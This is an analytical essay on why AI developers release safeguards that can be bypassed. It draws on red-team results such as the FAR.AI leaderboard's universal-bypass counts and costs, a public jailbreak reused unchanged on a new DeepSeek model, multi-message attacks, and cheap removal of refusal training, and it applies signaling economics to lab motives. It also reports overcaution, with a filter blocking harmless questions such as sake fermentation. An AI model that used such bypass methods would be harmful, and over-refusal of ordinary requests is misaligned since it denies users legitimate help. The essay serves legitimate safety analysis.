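# Why AI labs ship safeguards they know can be bypassed, and what that shows about their incentives

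## What a weak safeguard is, and when its weakness is visible

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models usually add safeguards, which are measures on or around a model meant to prevent harmful use or make it traceable. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon and a hidden mark in a generated image. Many safeguards fail against people who try to get round them, and developers often acknowledge this openly. This raises the question of what a company gains by releasing a safeguard that it expects some people to defeat.

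Anthropic supplied a clear case in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5. It also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The company therefore judged Fable 5 fit for general use because of its safeguards. Yet *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about the model's return after US export controls had forced a suspension, states that "it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to attempts to bypass its safeguards. The company had made the same point at launch, despite having doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before release.

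A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic sorts bypasses by how much they unlock. A minor bypass gets an answer that the filter blocked only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one works across a class of harmful requests. Anthropic expected many minor bypasses of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones, and said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal one.

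### The kinds of safeguard

Three kinds of safeguard matter most for the question of motive. A watermarking system slightly changes a model's output, such as a picture or a paragraph, to add a hidden pattern that a detector can recognize. Many developers also attach provenance metadata, a signed record of how the file was made, which can be stripped out. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that scores requests or draft answers, and the service blocks any that score as dangerous. A usage policy is a list of forbidden uses that the customer agrees to, which gives the developer grounds to close the account if it discovers a breach.

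In practice the families overlap. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had safeguards restricting its help with developing frontier language models, and that users could not see them at first. Anthropic apologized and made them visible, but defended technical enforcement on the grounds that it "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms." This reasoning implies that a usage policy without technical enforcement does least against the people most willing to break it.

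Another kind of safeguard is built into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers. In refusal training, a developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. Developers strengthen this safeguard by inventing attacks and training the model to resist them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this method needs specific examples of failure to train against, so attackers keep finding new weaknesses and developers keep fixing them. More than 100 experts assessed the evidence for the report, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations.

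Developers rely on some of these measures more than others when the stakes are highest. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research organization GovAI, covers five practices against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse: filtering the training data, further training of the model, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. The five do not include watermarks or usage policies.

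Most of these controls depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, alter them and run the model elsewhere. The classifier is a separate program, so a person who has the weights can leave it out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models together with their developers, found that basic techniques remove it cheaply. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the developer cannot patch a flaw in a copy it no longer hosts. The developer also cannot see what people ask that copy to do, so nobody can enforce the usage policy.

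Researchers have tried to build sturdier protection into a model's weights, for instance by training it to lose dangerous knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *Second Key Update*, an interim supplement to the international report, that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can undo this training. Removing dangerous material from the data before training looks more durable, though AISI considers it unclear how well this works in practice. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

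Hosting sites can still take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but this does not stop someone who has kept a copy. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

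### Strength as a cost to someone

A safeguard's strength can be measured by how much time, skill and money a given attacker needs to bypass it, and by the attacker's risk of being caught. This is more useful than asking whether anyone has ever beaten it, because by that test every safeguard on the market is weak.

AISI staff posed as misusers and attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. They found a universal bypass for each. The first took an expert ten minutes, because a publicly known flaw still worked. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded two identical failures, although the second bypass took about forty times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours, but gives no measurement. A specialist may be able to bypass a safeguard like the second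 one in a day, but it may still stop a teenager who loses interest after a few minutes.

Safeguards vary in strength even within one model. AISI researcher Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, described a model whose safeguards took his team about five hours to bypass for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. He found gaps nearly as wide between providers. Attack time is, as he says, a "pretty rough metric", because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know.

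The person who discovers a bypass may not be the person who uses it. A draft scale for rating bypasses, which Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, has one score for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique and another for how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A method that is already public gets the top score for ease of discovery. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score zero. If an expert spends seven hours finding a bypass and then publishes it, the next attacker may only need to copy it. A safeguard's strength therefore depends on the date as well as the attacker, and a safeguard that nobody maintains will get weaker as bypasses become public.

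The same scale also separates the strength of a safeguard from the value of what it protects. Anthropic imagines a bypass that lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The bypass would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool in this scenario could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same bypass scores zero for the capability it adds and does little harm.

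### Weak, known to be weak, and openly weak

Critics of AI companies often fail to distinguish between a safeguard being weak, its maker knowing that it is weak, and the public knowing that it is weak. These situations imply different things about the maker's motives.

A company can know that its safeguard has holes without knowing where the easily exploited ones are. Within three days of Fable 5's release, the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic judged the behavior to be routine defensive work, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company had predicted bypasses in general but, as far as its account shows, had not known about this one.

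Developers can also know more about their safeguards than they disclose, because they test them before release. Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring. An outsider who reads only the published results may think a safeguard is stronger than the developer does.

The safeguards that matter most here are visibly weak ones, which the developer and informed outsiders know people can bypass with little effort or money. An imperfect safeguard is not necessarily weak in this sense. In its remark about full robustness, Anthropic concedes that Fable 5's safeguards are imperfect, but it denies that they are easy to bypass. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company says it aimed to make bypasses either narrow or very expensive to produce. If that is accurate, Fable 5's classifiers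 are openly imperfect but not visibly weak. Watermarks are a better example, since published studies show that relatively simple processing can remove or forge them. Refusal training in an open-weight model is another.

The public can be wrong about how weak a safeguard is. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions shortly after release. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote on his security blog that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". At the end of June, Anthropic considered every bypass reported so far to be minor. Both accounts could be true, because "bypassed" can mean anything from overcoming an overcautious refusal to obtaining a working weapon. Davies noticed more generally that social media makes breaking models look easy, while some company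 papers make it look hard. The definition therefore refers to informed outsiders, not the general public.

### What the published evidence supports

Informed outsiders have plenty of evidence that safeguards in general can be bypassed. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. The figure comes from prompt-injection tests, in which attackers give a model inputs crafted to circumvent its safeguards, and covers major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. One study invited large numbers of people to attack models and collected over 60,000 successful attacks. The ten-try success rate had been falling, and the models tested are now more than a year old, so the figure is not a measurement of current systems. It is also a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would succeed in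 a single try.

It is much less certain whether safeguards prevent harm outside the laboratory. Models change quickly, realistic tests are hard to arrange, and there is hardly any systematic data. The 2026 report agreed and named the shortage of evidence across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers. Researchers have measured fairly well whether experts can defeat a safeguard, but have hardly measured how many would-be misusers it stops. Critics therefore go beyond the evidence when they infer from a successful bypass that a safeguard is useless, as do developers when they infer from the small number of known incidents that it works.

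Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of how well AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises. The companies did worst on securing their model weights against theft and best on content provenance, including watermarking. Strikingly, provenance measures are very easy to defeat. But the study measured whether companies kept their promises, not why, and a company might keep the watermarking promise because it is cheap, because outsiders can see it, or because it is easier than securing weights.

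### Why open weakness is puzzling

When a developer has itself published a safeguard's weakness, neither ignorance nor deception explains why it shipped the safeguard. Deception might explain the choice if the developer had hidden the weakness, since people who don't know about it still feel protected. But a regulator who has read that simple editing removes a watermark has little reason to feel safer because of it, and the watermark gives a forger who has read the same page little reason to stop. The developer still pays to build and maintain the watermark.

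The decision to ship safeguards that can be bypassed is most puzzling to people who follow the subject, and most people don't. Someone who sees a "made with AI" label may never learn how easily it can be removed. Admitting that safeguards are weak can also help the developer. When the government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 over a reported bypass, Anthropic defended itself by saying it had stated clearly at launch that every safeguard in the industry was open to some bypasses.

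There are six competing explanations for why developers ship weak safeguards, and more than one may be true of the same safeguard. The first is that nobody yet knows how to build a safeguard that stops every determined attacker, so developers ship the best they can make. The second is that weak safeguards deter casual misuse by people who would give up at a little resistance. Third, developers may want to show regulators that they are responsible, and perhaps head off stricter rules. The fourth explanation is commercial. Stronger protection may exist but block too many harmless requests, slow the product down or drive customers elsewhere. Fifth, the company may want to shift blame for any harm from itself to the user who broke the rule. Finally, the safeguard may be safety theater, which a company keeps because it reassures people and not because it prevents harm.

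## Avoidable and unavoidable weakness

The technical explanation has to come first, because if it is right, the others have little left to explain. A safeguard's weakness is evidence about the developer's motives only when the developer could have done better. If somebody defeats the best safeguard anyone knows how to build, outsiders learn nothing about the motives of the company that shipped it, because experts could bypass a careful company's safeguard as well as a careless one's.

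A practical way to tell whether a weakness is avoidable is to look at the defenses other developers already run. A defense that works in a research paper may be too slow or too expensive for a product with millions of users, or may block too many harmless requests, but one that a competitor runs on its own paying customers has proved practical at least once. A weakness is therefore avoidable if defenses already running at another developer would remove it. Any weakness that remains at the best-defended developer counts as unavoidable for now.

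This test is lenient. If every developer neglects the same problem, nobody is doing better, and shared neglect looks just like a technical limit.

Some weakness is unavoidable by this standard. Davies said in 2025 that his team at AISI had broken every model it had tested, and that the improvement so far had come from effort and investment. He had seen no evidence that the main cause was smarter models understanding the situation well enough to refuse, as people had once expected. If intelligence were the main cause, equally capable models would be about equally hard to break, so a large gap between them probably reflects how much work each developer put in.

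### Four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, measured that gap in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four flagship models with the same attacks: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, put together another 500 by hand.

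The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of them asked for dangerous technical detail without stating a purpose, and half made the harmful intent plain. An attack counted as a universal bypass for a domain only if it passed three rounds. It had to work on at least four of eight requests in that domain, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of the full 72.

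Automated graders checked whether each answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content. The team compared the graders' results with human labels on 600 answers. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The counts are therefore more likely too low than too high, especially since a few false positives could not lift an attack over a 75% threshold.

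| Model | Universal bypasses from 1,000 random attacks | Universal bypasses from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |

The expert put together 500 attacks without tailoring them to any model. Of these, 77% were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5 and 46% were on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none produced a universal bypass of the other two models. The team also found no universal bypass of the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the strong results don't depend on a single release.

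Biology was an exception, because neither kind of search found a universal bypass there for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore incorrectly states that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested.

### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal bypasses found. For Grok 4.5, 63 bypasses at $58 each implies a total of about $3,650.

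A real attacker needs only one bypass, and many of the 63 may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, screens each on eight requests, tests the survivors on about a hundred, and stops at the first reliable one. To correct for near-duplicates, they raised the estimate when the successful attacks resembled one another. Outside biology, this attacker would pay between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the screening step, the cost rises to as much as $954 on Grok and $6,200 on Gemini.

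Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain to break by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four breakable domains by the second method. The figures for single domains are therefore too sensitive to the choice of method to support much of an argument.

For the two models whose safeguards held, the researchers could only estimate a minimum cost for a successful attack. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, statisticians can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of the same sort would succeed. FAR.AI converted a limit of this kind into a minimum cost of $14,200. That figure depends on the size of the test as well as on the safeguards, since a larger test that still found no successful attack would have given a higher minimum. The same $14,200 applies to biology on Grok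 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All these sums cover only what the developer charges for running the model. They exclude wages and apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. As FAR.AI points out, they measure how hard a bypass is to find, not its market price, and a buyer might pay far more or far less for one. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

The biggest omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. FAR.AI left them out because they cost much more to run at this scale, but they can make a strong model look considerably weaker. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 closed models and found that 2.74% of single-message attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with 24.68% of attacks that continued over several messages. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 2.19% and 11.16%. Multi-message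 attacks were a risk for every model tested. According to the show notes for Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

The current state of the art gives a rough line between avoidable and unavoidable weakness. An expert can still bypass the best safeguards after weeks of work, so labs can't yet avoid that weakness. A model is well below this standard if someone can bypass its safeguards with a random mixture of well-known tricks, for a few hundred dollars at most.

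### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards formally draws such a line. A model meets the standard if its developer has deployed reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. According to Timm and colleagues, failing the standard shows that the developer lacks protection that others already have, though meeting it doesn't certify a model as secure. They based the standard on defenses that several leading developers have described publicly and run in their products, such as filters on requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it replies.

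This is very close to a definition of avoidable weakness, but FAR.AI did not add the missing defenses to Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeat the attacks. It inferred that the defenses would work because the developers that use them did well. The inference is reasonable, particularly for filters, which don't depend on how a developer trained its model. A smaller concern is that the comparison may be unfair, because FAR.AI tests models before release for many leading developers, and some of the four may have had more practice than others against attacks like these.

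The comparison with peers also depends on the choice of test. 0DIN's *LLM rankings*, which scores models against exploits that researchers have validated, ranks OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the weakest model, with 36% of attacks succeeding. Grok 4.20 follows at 34%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash does much better at 18%. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from another security company, F5, ranks Grok 4.7 above Claude Fable 5.1. These lists cover different models and attacks from FAR.AI's, so they don't refute its results, but they show that a claim that peers do better has to specify the harm. For help with mass-casualty weapons and serious cyberattacks, FAR.AI's test is more relevant than a general security score.

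Newer models have also replaced the four that FAR.AI tested. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reported in November 2026 that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google was still behind on this measure. The figures don't show whether the successful attacks were reusable, and reusable attacks were the reason Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was so poor.

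### An old bypass on a new model

FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them, but it had already tested one in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain.

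Two of the attacks took 45 and 150 minutes to develop. Somebody had already shared the third on social media as a bypass of the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model for every request. Struppek and colleagues estimated the effort for this attack at about 15 minutes.

This result is better evidence about whether the weakness was avoidable than the high success rates are. A developer can test a public bypass of its old model on its new one before release without Anthropic's classifiers or budget. DeepSeek either did not run this test, ran it and shipped the model anyway, or tried a fix that failed. The researchers could not tell which, and their post includes no reply from the company.

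DeepSeek has a possible defense for the weak refusals in V4-Pro's downloadable weights, but it doesn't extend to the company's hosted service. Refusal training is easy to remove from downloaded weights, so time spent strengthening it may be wasted. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, so by the peer test, weak refusals in an open-weight model are currently unavoidable. But the researchers attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could avoid this weakness by screening requests and answers, as closed developers do.

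The developer of an open-weight model can also limit what the model knows instead of training it to refuse. Moonshot, another Chinese company, removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. Yet Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% with a single reusable bypass. Moonshot accepted a less capable product to reduce one of the dangers, but judged by bypass tests alone, it would look as careless as DeepSeek.

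### From "could have" to "chose not to"

In its announcement, FAR.AI concludes from its leaderboard that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Outside biology, the claim that technology is not the limit is well supported, at least for the attacks in the test. Calling security a choice needs more argument, because a company can fall behind its peers without having decided to.

A developer may lack the people or the money to build better safeguards. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, beginning with the classifiers that Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and the layered defenses that OpenAI deployed that July. Rivals can read about these systems quickly, but gaining the same experience of running them takes much longer. FAR.AI replies that the methods are public and already in use, so nobody needs a scientific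 breakthrough. By July 2026 the other developers had also had about a year to follow. A shortage of money might excuse a small company, but it's hard to believe that Google couldn't fund the work.

Better evidence comes from differences within a single company, where staff and budget are the same. Google's service blocked at least 97% of FAR.AI's direct biology requests before Gemini 3.1 Pro began to answer, and none of the cyber requests. SpaceXAI's blocked more than 80% in biology and also none in cyber. The expert-guided attacks had found ten universal biology bypasses in the earlier Grok 4.3, and found none in Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other domains stayed about the same or rose. Both companies evidently know how to build a working filter. (Early blocking isn't the only way to protect a model: OpenAI's service stopped almost none of the chemical requests at that stage, and GPT-5.6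 Sol still had no universal bypass in chemistry.)

Cisco found a similar gap within one product, Grok 4.1 Fast, which has a reasoning mode that makes the model work through a problem before it answers. With that mode on, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages was about 45 percentage points lower. The more resistant mode already existed, although it takes more time and computing.

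Gleave says companies protect biology and not other areas partly because developers all started with biology, their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and a safeguard takes about a year to get right. He also thinks biology is easier to protect. In chemistry, for example, international conventions already list the weapons agents, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps heavily with legitimate industry. A chemistry filter will therefore either miss more dangerous questions or block more innocent ones. This makes success in biology weaker evidence that the same effort would have worked elsewhere.

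#### The cost of blocking too much

A developer may also tolerate fewer false positives than its peers. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every one of FAR.AI's direct requests, in all five domains, before the model began to answer. Gleave says that when he once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't count such errors, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, avoids this problem by also scoring how often each model answers harmless requests.

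A wide safety margin annoys relatively few customers in biology, but it would cost labs much more revenue in cybersecurity, because malicious code often resembles ordinary systems software and, as Gleave notes, coding agents are where the revenue is. Some sellers advertise the absence of refusals. Fireworks AI, which offers DeepSeek V4 Pro, leads its blog post *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* with "zero refusals" on 840 security tasks. Many customers for such a service will be defenders looking for flaws in their own software.

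This objection explains why a developer might leave a weakness in place, but it doesn't show that the weakness is unavoidable. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell coding models, and both accepted the trade-off. If SpaceXAI and Google held back for this reason, they made a commercial choice.

#### The case for giving bypasses a low priority

A developer could also conclude, after careful thought, that making safeguards harder to bypass doesn't deserve much effort yet. On this view, even an easy bypass does little harm if the model adds little to what attackers can already find. Strong safeguards take up skilled staff's time and get in the way of legitimate users, including researchers who need to study models without restrictions. The same staff could work on risks that might become far graver, such as losing control of much more capable systems. Some work on preventing bypasses would still be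 worthwhile as practice for later, but it shouldn't be a company's top priority.

The argument is respectable, and it means that an outsider can't conclude from a weak safeguard alone that a developer is indifferent to safety. But it holds only while models can't give real help with biological weapons. Its defenders can accept that developers will need strong protection after that, and by July 2026 models were much closer to that point. Timm and colleagues note that some models had begun to cross their developers' own thresholds for high risk, and that outside tests had found them highly capable in biology and cybersecurity. Gleave cites Cambridge University research which found that members of the terrorist group Boko Haram had used chatbots to develop and troubleshoot explosives.

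The pattern at Google and SpaceXAI partly fits the argument. A company that ranked dangers by severity might well guard against biological threats first, since an engineered disease could kill more people than a bomb. But cyber fits the argument badly, because it's among the domains where models had become most capable, yet neither company's service had blocked any direct cyber requests before the model answered. The commercial explanation accounts for that more easily.

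The companies have said little that would settle whether the weakness was avoidable. Rohin Shah, who directs work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, responded that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because bypasses differ in severity. He added that Google tests its models extensively and keeps improving its safeguards. He didn't argue that the weakness was acceptable or that fixing it would have cost too much. SpaceXAI did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

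#### When the developer already knows

The evidence that a developer has chosen to leave a specific weakness in place is strongest when someone has told the developer about it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote, describes how developers respond when FAR.AI reports a bypass. They listen, but they dispute how severe it is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. On the podcast, Gleave said that one developer responded to a universal bypass that FAR.AI considered highly severe with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap," while another treated the same kind of finding as its top priority.

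Gleave doesn't name either company, and his organization has an interest in developers taking its reports seriously. The first company may have sincerely disagreed about the severity. But it knew about the problem and had decided, at least for the time being, that other work mattered more. It would have trouble arguing that nothing could be done, since another developer was ready to act at once on a similar finding.

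## What a safeguard can signal, and to whom

A lab that decides not to strengthen a safeguard must still choose between shipping the weak version and shipping nothing. Even if the weak version stops no attacker, it may be worth its cost if someone who sees it thinks better of the lab. Economists call this kind of spending signaling. In their theory, an observer should be impressed only under fairly strict conditions, which a cheap safeguard usually doesn't meet.

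### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell productive workers from unproductive ones before hiring them. Every applicant will claim to be productive, so the employer looks for something that applicants had to spend money, time or effort to get, such as education. Education helps the employer tell them apart only if it takes productive workers less money, time or effort. If it took everyone the same, everyone would respond to the same wage offer by getting the same amount of education.

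In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to anyone with less. Less productive workers won't get y* of education if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. More productive workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

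The same reasoning applies to a lab that wants others to think it careful. Being believed might bring it lighter regulation, a contract or better press. A safeguard is informative only if it costs a careful lab less than this benefit and a careless lab more:

cost to a careful lab < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless lab

Suppose the benefit is 10 for either lab. A strong safeguard costs the careful lab 4, because it already employs people who test and repair such systems. It would cost the careless lab 14, because it would have to hire those people and would lose customers who came for a model that never refuses. The careful lab gains 6 by shipping the safeguard and the careless lab would lose 4, so only the careful lab ships it. Now suppose the safeguard is a label that costs either lab 1. Each lab gains 9 by adding it, so both do, and the observer can't tell from the label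 which lab is careful.

In practice, the cost of a safeguard may differ between companies for reasons unrelated to how much they care about safety. A rich, careless company might be able to afford a strong classifier when a small, careful one can't, and then the classifier shows only which company has money. Leaving out a cheap safeguard can also be a signal. If every respectable lab adds a label, a lab without one looks suspicious, so even a lab that expects no praise for the label has a reason to add it.

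### Cheap talk

Labs also make statements about their safeguards, which takes almost no money or effort. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender whose message influences the actions of a receiver with somewhat different interests. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The receiver can learn more when the two parties' interests are closer.

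Anthropic's remark that full robustness is probably impossible is vague, because it is equally true of a safeguard that an expert can bypass in ten minutes and one that takes weeks. A regulator would like to know which kind a lab has, and a lab with the ten-minute safeguard would rather not say. If every lab wants the regulator to think as well of it as possible, however good its safeguards are, then the regulator learns nothing from a claim to be careful that a careless lab could make just as easily.

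Reputation can make claims more informative. Spence deliberately limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. But AI labs are few and release new models every few months, so a lab caught exaggerating may be doubted at its next release.

A lab's announcement that its safeguards meet some standard is a credible signal only if false announcements are likely enough to be exposed. Suppose the announcement costs 1 to make and brings a benefit of 10. Outside testers expose half of all false announcements, and exposure costs a lab 20, including the lost benefit. A careless lab would expect to pay 1 + ½ × 20 = 11 for a benefit of 10, so it stays quiet, while a careful lab pays only 1. Testing at this rate makes the announcement a costly signal instead of cheap talk. If testers exposed only a tenth of false announcements, the careless lab would expect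 to pay 3 and would make the claim too.

### What each audience can check

Government officials vary widely in what they can check. AISI's staff attack models themselves and can time how long a bypass takes. An official elsewhere who is drafting a rule on AI content may have only the companies' documents, a demonstration and newspaper reports. A weak safeguard is much more likely to impress an official who has no test results.

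A business customer that runs the model on its own work will quickly notice if a safeguard blocks harmless requests. It is much less likely to notice if a safeguard lets harmful ones through, unless someone uses a bypass against the customer. Customers can consult published security rankings, but these differ, for example on Grok and Claude models. Buyers therefore see the drawbacks of a strict safeguard more clearly than its benefits.

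The public can see a label on a picture or a refusal in a chat window, but has to rely on others' reports to know how easily someone could remove the label or get round the refusal.

Independent researchers are in a better position, because they can attack a model and publish what happens, as FAR.AI did. But they also need some assurance that the company won't cut off their access or sue them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gave 16 companies an average score of 34.4% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and eight scored zero. The paper cites earlier research that found unclear company policies discourage this work.

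Rival labs are probably the hardest to impress. They have the researchers' skills and know from their own products what a good safeguard requires. They also have a stake in one another's conduct. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when a firm fails to regulate itself. A lab therefore benefits if its rivals are careful, but is tempted to leave the effort to them. If it sees a competitor escape criticism with a token safeguard, it may decide that it needs nothing better.

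### How one safeguard persuades some people and alarms others

These audiences can draw opposite conclusions from the same watermark because they have different beliefs about how much effort it took and what else the lab could have done. An official who thinks watermarking takes serious effort may conclude that the lab is careful, since a careless lab wouldn't have bothered. A researcher who knows that the watermark took little effort and that simple editing removes it has no reason to draw that conclusion. If the researcher also knows that careful labs usually ship something better, the watermark becomes evidence that this lab is careless.

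In Spence's model such disagreements don't last, because the employer eventually learns how productive each worker is and adjusts the next wage offer. People who see AI images get much less feedback. Someone fooled by a fake photograph usually doesn't find out that somebody removed a watermark from it, so an overly generous opinion of watermarks can survive for years.

But a lab can't count on keeping what one audience knows from the others. Researchers publish their results, journalists repeat them and officials hear about them, as happened when a report of a bypass led the US government to suspend Fable 5. A lab that openly admits its safeguards' weaknesses is partly protected, because experts can't then accuse it of hiding them.

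### Heading off stricter rules

The regulatory-signaling explanation is that labs ship weak safeguards to keep governments from imposing stricter rules. For this to work, a lab must fear such rules and be right that visible effort makes them less likely. Officials must also be unable or unwilling to measure how strong the safeguard is, since a weak one would otherwise count against the lab.

The fear is plausible but not universal. Several large developers opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. But a lab that already meets a proposed standard may welcome a law that forces its competitors to catch up, and it would have no reason to try to prevent it. A lab also doesn't need the motive of preventing regulation to mark AI content where the law already requires it.

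There is a well-developed theory of how voluntary effort can forestall a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a working paper that the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in revised form in 2000, models a polluting industry. The firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to inform themselves, organize and lobby for regulation. The firms then produce and sell their goods.

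Because campaigning is costly for consumers, firms can prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing less than a law would require. Suppose, to simplify, that a law would be worth 10 to consumers and the campaign would cost them 4. Campaigning would leave them with a gain of 6, so a voluntary cleanup worth slightly more than 6 is enough to dissuade them. The firms also save the money they would have spent on lobbying. In the full model, the voluntary cleanup also changes what a campaign would achieve, because consumers then have less to gain from a law and firms have more to lose.

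Firms can make less voluntary effort when it is harder for consumers to campaign for regulation. If it is hard enough, consumers will never campaign and firms needn't do anything. If campaigning becomes very easy, satisfying consumers may cost firms more than fighting them, and voluntary effort may stop. Each firm would also like the others to do the cleanup, so an industry can forestall regulation in more situations when its members coordinate.

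Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this theory on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. In states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups, factories released less per dollar of goods shipped. This pattern fits the theory that firms clean up when threatened with regulation, but the evidence is only suggestive because cleaner technology was spreading at the same time and nobody had collected comparable data before 1987.

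Forestalling a law isn't necessarily bad for the public. Under certain conditions, consumers in this model are better off than if they had campaigned for a law and won, because they get a cleanup without the expense of a campaign. A lab that hopes to avoid regulation could likewise be offering the public a reasonable bargain.

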